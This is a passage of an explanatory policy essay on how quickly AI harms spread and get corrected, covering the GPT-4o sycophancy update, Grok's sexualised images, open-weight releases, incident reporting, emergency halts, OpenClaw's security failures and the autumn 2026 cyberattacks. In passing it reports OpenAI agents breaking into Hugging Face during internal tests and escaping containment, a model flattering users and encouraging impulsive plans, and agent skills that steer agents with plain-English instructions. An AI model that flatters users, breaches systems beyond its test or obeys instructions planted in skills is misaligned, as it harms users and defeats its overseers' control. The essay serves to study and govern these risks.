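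The gap is similar at OpenAI, which had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers earlier in 2026, according to its *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. In September, 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work or the programming tool Codex, about 3% of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The share using ChatGPT for work is higher, because many people also use the ordinary chatbot for that. It is also growing fast, since Codex had only about 2 million weekly users earlier in the year.

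### The argument that diffusion takes decades

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that society will have time to adjust to AI. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the world.

*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the claim that AI helps or harms people only once somebody uses it. An invention first has to be turned into a product, then people have to adopt it, and then working practices have to change across society. A slide presentation for the World Bank (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*) uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors are the product. Some individuals now use these editors to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually everybody might have highly personalised software. Even a sudden jump in what models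 can do would have to pass through all these stages before it changed the economy.

This is mostly right, but a company can use a model before releasing it as a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone outside the company had adopted them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that making a technology available does not mean people use it. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it took up just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a chatbot is much cheaper to try than a computer was. They write that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

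The 2026 figures are roughly what they would expect. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each spent an hour of an eight-hour day on it, that would be 2% of all working hours (0.16 × 1/8). But human hours are becoming a poor measure, because agents can work unattended. Over a single summer, agents at OpenAI went from working fewer hours than the research staff to working about three times as many. Few organisations could change this fast, though, because OpenAI makes the agents and employs people who are unusually good at using them.

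The third premise is that organisations have to rebuild themselves around a new technology before they gain much from it. With electricity, this took nearly 40 years from Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change their hiring and training. McKinsey's profit figure fits this pattern. Even the critic oliviahelens, who rejects the word "normal" in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks those who use it are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

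AI needs less rebuilding than electricity did, though, because most offices already have the computers and networks. Some workers can also lose their jobs without any reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. A client who used to send a text to a freelance translator can paste it into a chatbot instead, without changing anything else in the business.

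Finally, they argue that safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because companies couldn't safely expand each trial until the previous one had gone well. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the FDA does with medical devices.

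Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool by the time outside researchers published its failure rate, so caution in medicine did not stop a bad product from spreading.

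People can also use AI without waiting for a cautious institution to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people ask chatbots about taxes and welfare while governments hesitate to offer such a service. A patient can likewise ask a chatbot about symptoms years before the local hospital buys an approved system.

They allow that people may adopt AI too fast for regulators to intervene, but in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. Their argument still holds up fairly well for harms that need deep integration. An AI system can't cause a blackout by running a power grid badly until a grid operator has bought it, connected it and given it control, and a regulator can step in at each point. Mass unemployment would also require changes at many employers, though the losses among translators suggest that particular occupations could be hit quickly.

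### Harms that need only access

Fraudsters can use a new system without waiting for anyone to reorganise. In early 2024 an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which fraudsters had faked the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues. Arup didn't have to adopt AI to be harmed by it, and neither did the girls in Almendralejo whose schoolmates made fake nudes of them. Similarly, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

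Harm to vulnerable users requires use, often regular use, but only by a tiny share of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, and the same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million. ChatGPT had not necessarily harmed these people and may have helped many of them. But if an update made its answers to them worse, more than a million people could be exposed within a week, even if few businesses had adopted AI by then.

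Narayanan and Kapoor also propose countering misuse by defending the places where attacks arrive. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and AI can improve the filter. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do.

This is good advice, but it is harder to follow if adoption is as slow as they argue. A criminal can get a new capability by opening an account, while a hospital that wants better defences may have to find the money, buy a system, connect it to old equipment and train its staff. If organisations take years to adopt useful AI, many will take years to adopt AI defences too. Large companies are further ahead. Nearly 90 of the 100 biggest in America use Google's AI service for businesses, but three-quarters of all American businesses don't use AI at all.

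Defences spread much faster when potential victims don't have to adopt anything. An email provider can improve its fraud filter overnight for every customer, including small firms that have never bought an AI product, because the filter runs on the provider's servers.

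## Correcting a harmful system after it has reached millions

An AI company can withdraw a bad update as quickly as an email provider can improve a filter, if the model runs on the company's own servers. The number of people harmed in the meantime depends on how many use the system and how long the company takes to notice the problem and fix it:

people harmed before correction = user-days before correction × daily harm rate

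Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot every day, an update seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them daily, and the company corrects it after four days. Over 2 billion user-days (a user-day is one person using the system on one day), the update would harm about 20,000 people. If the chatbot had instead started with no users and grown evenly to 500 million over five years, it would have gained about 274,000 users a day. Its first four days would have totaled 2.2 million user-days, with about 22 people harmed.

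This comparison leaves out one advantage of the fast launch, that problems show up sooner. Suppose nobody notices the problem until 1,000 people have been harmed. The fast product reaches that number in about five hours and the slow one in 27 days. If the company then takes four days to fix the problem, the fast product harms another 20,000 people and the slow one about 320. Fast spread therefore means that each day of delay after discovery harms far more people, even if no more are harmed before anyone notices.

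The formula weights all harms equally and counts someone harmed on two days as two people. It assumes a constant harm rate, although misuse can spread as people copy one another. It also leaves out harm after the correction, when a fake picture may still be circulating. It requires daily user counts, which companies rarely publish.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. The model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

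OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that reward a model's answers in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also made several other changes that looked beneficial individually but together seem to have weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

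The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the users' approval, and it released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI had recognised the problem three days after the release began and finished correcting it after about five.

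Regulators seem to have played no part in this. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so an outside agency would have had no reason to look. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI and six other companies how they assess chatbots that act as companions, but this was a general inquiry and came more than four months after the rollback.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes. It also admitted that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use. If so, some faults will always reach the public, and how quickly they are corrected will matter however good the tests become.

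### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X that takes requests from users. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could ask the account to edit a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, and it would post the result publicly.

Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

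The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and also counted images of men and children. It estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

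Outsiders spotted the problem quickly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) shows that the press was reporting it by 3 January. Two days later, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Researchers could count these images because the account posted them publicly, but they could not have counted sycophantic answers in private ChatGPT conversations the same way.

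X was slower to act. By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them, but that account publishes a chatbot's output, so the post may not have reflected a company decision. In its first official statement, on 3 January, X's safety team blamed users and threatened to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

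On 8 January, X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying customers, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to edit real people into revealing clothes, Kapoor (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Neither limit covered Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

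The two companies had different reasons to hurry. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model. X's head of product reported record engagement on 6 January, at the height of the trend, but did not mention the images. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, and Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which included the direction to "assume good intent". xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

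### How regulators responded to Grok

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, started quickly. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). X imposed its first limit the day before the 9 January deadline, so Ofcom's pressure may have helped, although X also faced bad publicity and pressure from other governments. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. A national block works quickly, but it prevents harmless uses of the chatbot and does nothing for victims in other countries.

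The investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before reaching a final one. On 3 February it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the same day Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act for chatbots. The duties at issue apply to services where users share content with each other, which is why Ofcom is investigating X. In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) said the regulator was still gathering evidence.

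The European Union opened its own case on 26 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described it as still undecided on 3 December.

| Step | GPT-4o update, days from 24 April 2025 | Grok's image tool, days from 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem becomes clear | 3, to OpenAI | Within 5, in the press |
| Company's first limit | 3 | 10 |
| Company's further correction | 5, for all users | 16, on X only |
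| Regulator's first contact | None known before the rollback | 7 |
| First national block | None | 12 |
| Formal investigations | None known before the rollback | 14 (UK) and 28 (EU) |
| Ruling by Ofcom or the Commission | None | None after 11 months |

Britain and the EU already had rules that should have applied before the launch. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change. EU law requires a platform to send the European Commission a risk report before it makes a change with a critical effect on its risks. The Commission asks in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) whether X did so before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

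If the regulators confirm these failures, much of the harm will have come from a check that X skipped or did badly. New technology doesn't explain that failure, though X's reach made it far more harmful. Vergnolle therefore asks whether the EU needed its new ban on tools that make fake nudes as much as it needed to enforce its existing law. The ban does cover tools outside social networks, which the older rules missed.

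Ofcom wants to be able to act sooner. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block a service. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety admits that going through the courts is not "particularly speedy" (Griffiths, 2026). Even a temporary order needs almost as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggests giving Ofcom the power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases.

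A power like that could cut the delay from months to days. It might have meant switching off Grok's photo editing on about 6 January while Ofcom investigated. But Ofcom would sometimes order a company to withdraw a lawful feature because of early reports that turned out to be wrong, so the power would need a time limit and a quick appeal. It would also do little about companies that ignore Ofcom. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling more than £7 million and had collected £135,000. Most of the fined companies were small and based abroad, though, and Ofcom expects large ones to pay.

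### Releases that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI and X could both change their systems for every user because the models ran on company servers. These changes affect only future use, so restricting Grok did not delete the pictures that people had already saved and shared.

Nobody can roll back an open-weight model the way OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, as Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out afterwards. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies go on working.

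The company Runway published the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a public dataset used to train such models contained links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. They recommended withdrawing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then other people had uploaded copies elsewhere.

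An open-weight release has no correction date to put in the formula. Suppose a million people use an open model every day and 80% of them switch to a repaired version at once. The other 200,000 still use the old version every day. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 user-days, two more people are harmed each day, or 730 a year, for as long as the group keeps using the old version. The real rate in this group would probably be higher, because people who want the harmful behaviour have the most reason not to switch.

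Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can replace a harmful version on its own servers. Copies that people run on their own machines can't be recalled, but this also protects users. The developer can't make a business's copy sycophantic overnight, and nobody can take away a model that the business depends on.

A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. It would discover some faults while it could still fix them for everyone. People who need a model they can run privately would have to wait, and the developer would still miss any problem that appears only after somebody fine-tunes the weights.

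### Releasing to a few people first

Staged release means giving a system to a small group and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. It reduces the number of user-days before correction even if the company is no quicker to notice a fault. For the chatbot with 500 million daily users and a four-day correction, the numbers are:

| Who gets the update in the first four days | User-days | People harmed |
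|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 billion | 20,000 |
| 10% of users | 200 million | 2,000 |
| 1% of users | 20 million | 200 |
| 10,000 volunteers | 40,000 | Probably none |

The last row is the least useful for finding the fault, even though it looks best. With an expected 0.4 cases in four days, there is about a 67% chance that no volunteer comes to harm, and even one case would be easy to dismiss. To catch rare harms, a company has to expose a fairly large group to them while its other users wait for any improvements.

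A staged release also works only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it measured whether people liked the answers. A model trained to please people will do well on that measure, so a longer trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published the weights, so it looked for misuse between releases and said it had found no strong evidence of any. In August, two computer scientists released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release had given others about six months to prepare before that copy appeared.

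In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. This kind of staged release aims more to give defenders a head start than to find faults in the model, and trusted partners are unlikely to show a company how criminals would misuse its product.

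How long the head start lasts depends on competitors. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, as the estimates above suggest, defenders have about half a year. Anthropic decides which organisations are in the group, and those outside it get less help during that time. A small hospital may need software repairs as much as a large bank does, but it is less likely to be chosen.

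### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several laws and codes now make developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

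The EU code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

These deadlines would not have sped up the correction of GPT-4o. OpenAI recognised the problem on 27 April and finished the rollback around 29 April. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 April and a 15-day deadline on 12 May. The American laws probably wouldn't have required a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. It doesn't obviously cover flattery or fake nudes. The EU's category of other serious harm is broader and includes harm to mental health.

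Reporting lets other people learn about a problem sooner. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. A regulator that receives reports from every large developer could prompt similar reviews even when an incident never reaches the press.

A reporting deadline starts to run only when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months of contractor chats before the company noticed, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that. Strict deadlines could even discourage a company from searching thoroughly for incidents. They also take up engineers' time in the first days of an emergency, when the engineers know least about what happened, and agency staff have to read the reports. A short first report with a fuller one later, which the EU code allows, seems a sensible compromise.

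### Stopping a system in seconds

After its agents broke into Hugging Face and containment failed in other cases, OpenAI built a central system for halting its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November 2026, says the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI presents it as part of its controls on frontier development, not as a switch for ChatGPT, but the same speed would make a large difference to a public service. If 500 million people were using a chatbot, 35 seconds would add about 200,000 user-days of use, enough to harm two people at the rate used here.

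But a halt shortens only the last stage. In the four-day example, suppose noticing the fault and deciding what to do take three days and the rollback takes one. An instant rollback would prevent about 5,000 of the 20,000 cases, while noticing the fault two days sooner would prevent 10,000.

Shutting a system down completely also does harm. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it had an earlier version ready, so people could keep using ChatGPT. If it had switched the model off, students, programmers and other companies' customers would have lost the service while OpenAI looked for a fix. The more people depend on a system, the more harm a shutdown over a false alarm does, and the longer a careful manager will hesitate to order one. Companies can make that decision easier by keeping the previous version running, or by preparing smaller measures like the change OpenAI made to the model's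 instructions on the Sunday night.

A government can also order a withdrawal, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. But such an order works only if a company controls the servers running the model, so it would not have worked if people had already downloaded the weights.

Fast halts are most useful for agents, which can do a lot of damage in the hours before a person reads their logs. The order to halt would have to come from somebody watching live or from monitoring software. Software can react in seconds, but it will sometimes stop harmless work, and at OpenAI one mistaken halt could interrupt experiments that have been running for days. Even a correct halt can't undo the leak of a password that an agent has already sent to another computer.

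## How the three properties combine

Few systems have all three properties in full. OpenAI, for example, needs enormous numbers of computers to improve its models quickly and to serve hundreds of millions of people. A company that runs that many computers is large, and regulators know where to find it. OpenAI can also halt its agents within seconds because it controls the computers they run on. A small team is harder to find, but it usually depends on a large company for its model.

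| System | Improves fast, with AI's help | Built by a small team | Reaches millions quickly | Whom a regulator can approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | No | Yes | OpenAI, which can reverse an update |
| Google's open-weight Gemma 4 | Partly; it trails the best closed models | No, but small teams adapt it | Yes | Google, mainly before release |
| A fake-nude app | Only when somebody releases a better image model | Yes | Yes | Hosting, advertising and payment firms |
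| A chatbot trained from scratch for under $100 | No | Yes | No | Nobody in particular, but it can do little harm |

Some combinations are easier to govern than the separate properties suggest. AI is speeding up research most at a few companies with vast computing power, so a government that wants to monitor this needs access to only a handful of organisations. If the resulting model runs on company servers, its owner can also correct it for everyone, though owners may act slowly, as X did in response to Grok's sexualised images.

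Fast improvement is harder to govern when many small teams can build on it. When a large developer publishes the weights of a better model, every small team that uses its models can adopt the improvement the same day, including teams that run scams. The authorities then have to deal with a new ability and thousands of new users at once. Keeping the weights private would avoid this, but would leave more power with a few companies.

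### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is probably the best example of one system with all three properties. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. People install it on their own computers and send it requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read their email, browse the web and run commands. Its earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

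OpenClaw relies on a separate language model, such as Claude or GPT. When a message arrives, OpenClaw sends it to the model along with the user's stored notes and instructions. The model chooses an action, and OpenClaw carries it out on the user's machine. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) notes that users can swap one model for another without changing the rest of the agent.

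Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February, 82 days after the first change to its code, OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. By late August it had about 388,000 stars. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. In April OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). That is a large number for a weekend project, though ChatGPT has roughly 400 times as many weekly users.

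The software also changed quickly as it spread. OpenClaw's developers published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. They then spent nearly seven weeks on version 2.0, which came out in August with work from 933 contributors. That version contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted, so the developers accepted changes nearly five times as fast in those weeks as they had before.

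The team had grown, which explains some of this, but AI also helped. Some contributors ran what one maintainer calls "automated software factories", which submitted hundreds of proposed changes at once. People who could not program had agents write changes, some of which the maintainers accepted. Maintainers also used AI to review the code, and the team used OpenClaw itself to build version 2.0.

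### Security failures

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a single click could give a stranger control of a user's OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw's control page would read a server address from a web link, connect to that server without asking, and send it the user's token, a digital key to the agent. An attacker only had to put their own server's address in a link and persuade the user to open it.

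The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. NIST published its record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database on 1 February. No regulator could have acted much faster, but the fix protected only people who installed it.

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories, or published notices of flaws, for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 150 arrived in the second half of February, while the developers were still fixing the first 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May, which is almost six a day, or about 12 for every release at OpenClaw's average pace. If an inspector had spent a month testing one version, about 14 newer releases would have come out in that time.

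The number of advisories is a poor measure of harm. OpenClaw's fame attracted researchers who would have ignored an obscure program, and an advisory often means that somebody has repaired the flaw. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* traced the repairs for 472 of the 602 advisories. Counts also vary with the method, since *ASTELD* (2026) reports only a little over 100 advisories in public trackers over roughly the same months. More worryingly, *ASTELD* also reports that of about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw connected to the open internet, more than 15,000 had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands on them.

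Suwansathit and colleagues blame much of the trouble on OpenClaw's design. Each part had its own rules for whom to trust, so repairing one part left similar mistakes in others. For example, the software that connected OpenClaw to 15 messaging platforms repeatedly identified approved senders by details that a sender could change. Three flaws, none of them critical alone, could also together give an attacker control of the computer.

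Criminals could also attack users without exploiting any of these flaws, by persuading them to install something harmful. OpenClaw users can download "skills", which are files that teach the agent a new task, from a marketplace called ClawHub. Publishing a skill took one file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the keys to people's AI accounts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers gave them names like those of popular skills and inflated their download counts.

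OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill when it is published and again each day. The service blocks known malware and uses a language model to look for suspicious behaviour. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent with ordinary English and no malicious code. Stricter defaults would have helped too, but users complained when the maintainers limited which files the agent could reach.

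### How companies and governments reacted

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation now employs the core team and signs every release. OpenAI, Amazon and others fund it but do not control it. Microsoft launched a similar assistant and made it possible to run OpenClaw on Windows inside a container, which limits what the agent can reach.

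In March, Anthropic limited how Claude subscribers could use its models in open agent software. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* (2026) immediately showed them how to switch to an open-weight model, through a hosting company or on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model supplier can therefore disrupt a product like OpenClaw but can't shut it down. A supplier that wanted to stop a dangerous agent would have the same difficulty, although the agent might work less well with a weaker model.

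Governments acted within weeks. The Dutch data protection authority published a warning on 12 February, 79 days after the first change to OpenClaw's code. It told people not to use such agents on computers with confidential data, and said about a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware. PPC Land reports that it also reminded organisations that European data protection law applied even if their software was open source. The authority did not need a new law to do this, but it asked for confirmation that the EU's AI Act covers agents like OpenClaw.

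China went further. On 10 March its national computer emergency team warned that attackers could take full control of the OpenClaw agent, while several local governments were offering money to projects that used it, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies (2)* (2026) reported that state agencies and the largest banks received notices telling them not to install OpenClaw on office computers, and that some staff had to report copies they already had. The industry ministry's vulnerability database then issued "six dos and six don'ts", Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual a few days later.

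These measures applied to users, especially government employees, whom governments could reach quickly. Banning the software from office computers does not fix it or protect people who use it at home. But the Dutch and Chinese responses show that an authority can do something useful long before it finishes a new rule about agents.

### What OpenClaw borrowed

OpenClaw shows that a very small team can build something influential, at least at first. As it grew, it gained hundreds of contributors, a legal owner and paid staff, so regulators now know whom to contact. This may often happen to successful open-source projects, because somebody has to maintain them. It is less likely with products like fake-nude apps, whose operators have good reason to stay hidden.

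It also spread fast, but people run their own copies and may keep an old one for months, so updates don't reach them the way ChatGPT's do. This helps explain the thousands of vulnerable copies.

OpenClaw improves itself in small ways. Its developers used their agents to write better agent software, and an agent can write new skills for itself. But its improvement comes mostly from models that other companies trained, which give the agent its ability to reason and plan. In November 2026, OpenClaw tied itself more closely to those models by letting people use a newly launched one without updating OpenClaw. A test of the agent from October may therefore be a poor guide to the same agent in December, even if its code hasn't changed.

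Existing compute and revenue thresholds do not cover products like OpenClaw. Its makers train no frontier model and sell nothing, while the companies whose models it uses do not decide which files or accounts an agent can access. Responsibility for a harmful action could lie with the user, the foundation, the author of a skill or the model's developer. OpenClaw has all three properties, but different people are responsible for each.

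### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming cheap and widely available. During this time, only a few companies and their customers have the capability, so everybody else has a chance to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes the idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, where she calls these periods "adaptation buffers". She thinks making good use of them is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

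*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three things people could do with the time: avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. For example, a hospital could protect itself against AI that finds software flaws by disconnecting old equipment from the internet, installing security updates faster and keeping copies of its records.

Suppose a new model can break into software that most hospitals use. A government starts writing a rule that requires better defences on the day this capability appears. The rule takes 18 months to write, and hospitals then need six months to comply.

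| Response | Time needed | If the window is 24 months | If the window is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government finishes the rule | 18 months | 6 months early | 9 months late |
| Hospitals comply with the rule | 24 months | Just in time | 15 months late |
| Hospitals start at once, without waiting for the rule | 6 months | 18 months early | 3 months early |

When the window shrinks from 24 months to 9, a timetable that takes the full 24 months leaves hospitals exposed for 15 months, unless the government starts that long before the capability appears. Hospitals that start immediately don't need better forecasts, but they do need money, staff and a reason to act before anyone requires them to.

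The example assumes that everyone learns of the capability at once, but a company may use a new model internally for months first. If outsiders learn of the capability three months into a nine-month window, they have six months left, and even hospitals that start immediately have no time to spare.

Falling training costs alone probably would not shrink a window that much. To cut the two-year wait in the earlier example to nine months, costs would have to fall about 460-fold a year instead of tenfold, far above the high estimates. A large developer can close the window much sooner by training a comparable model and publishing the weights.

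Faster research at the leading companies could shorten or lengthen the window. If the best open-weight model is five points behind the leader on a capability index and both improve by 14 points a year, the open-weight model reaches the leader's current level in about four months. If both improve twice as fast, it takes about two months. But if only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows to 19 points after a year, and the open-weight model then needs about 16 months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

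AI research that benefits only the leading developers could widen their lead and therefore give society more time to prepare for each new danger. It would also leave fewer people in control of the most powerful systems, and the public might know less about those systems. Followers can narrow the gap by distilling the leaders' models, and thieves can close it in a day by stealing the weights.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

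Regulators had warning of the increase in cyberattacks in autumn 2026. In June, the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, warned in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026) that AI makes it faster and easier to find and exploit flaws, so defenders have less time to intervene. The AFM considered small and medium-sized firms especially vulnerable and recommended prompt security updates, good monitoring, fast incident response and basic protective measures.

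On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of existing kinds, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

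Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is more than 7.7 times the daily rate in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not separate them from the rest. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

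The timing fits the idea of an adaptation window. If open-weight models needed four to seven months to match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, they would have caught up between August and November. The UK agency dates the rise to September.

The match may be a coincidence, though. The attackers were using familiar methods, so cheaper and less capable agents than Mythos Preview may have been enough. Some of them used resold access to models. A criminal who buys a stolen account doesn't have to wait for anybody to publish comparable weights, so the adaptation window can end early for that criminal.

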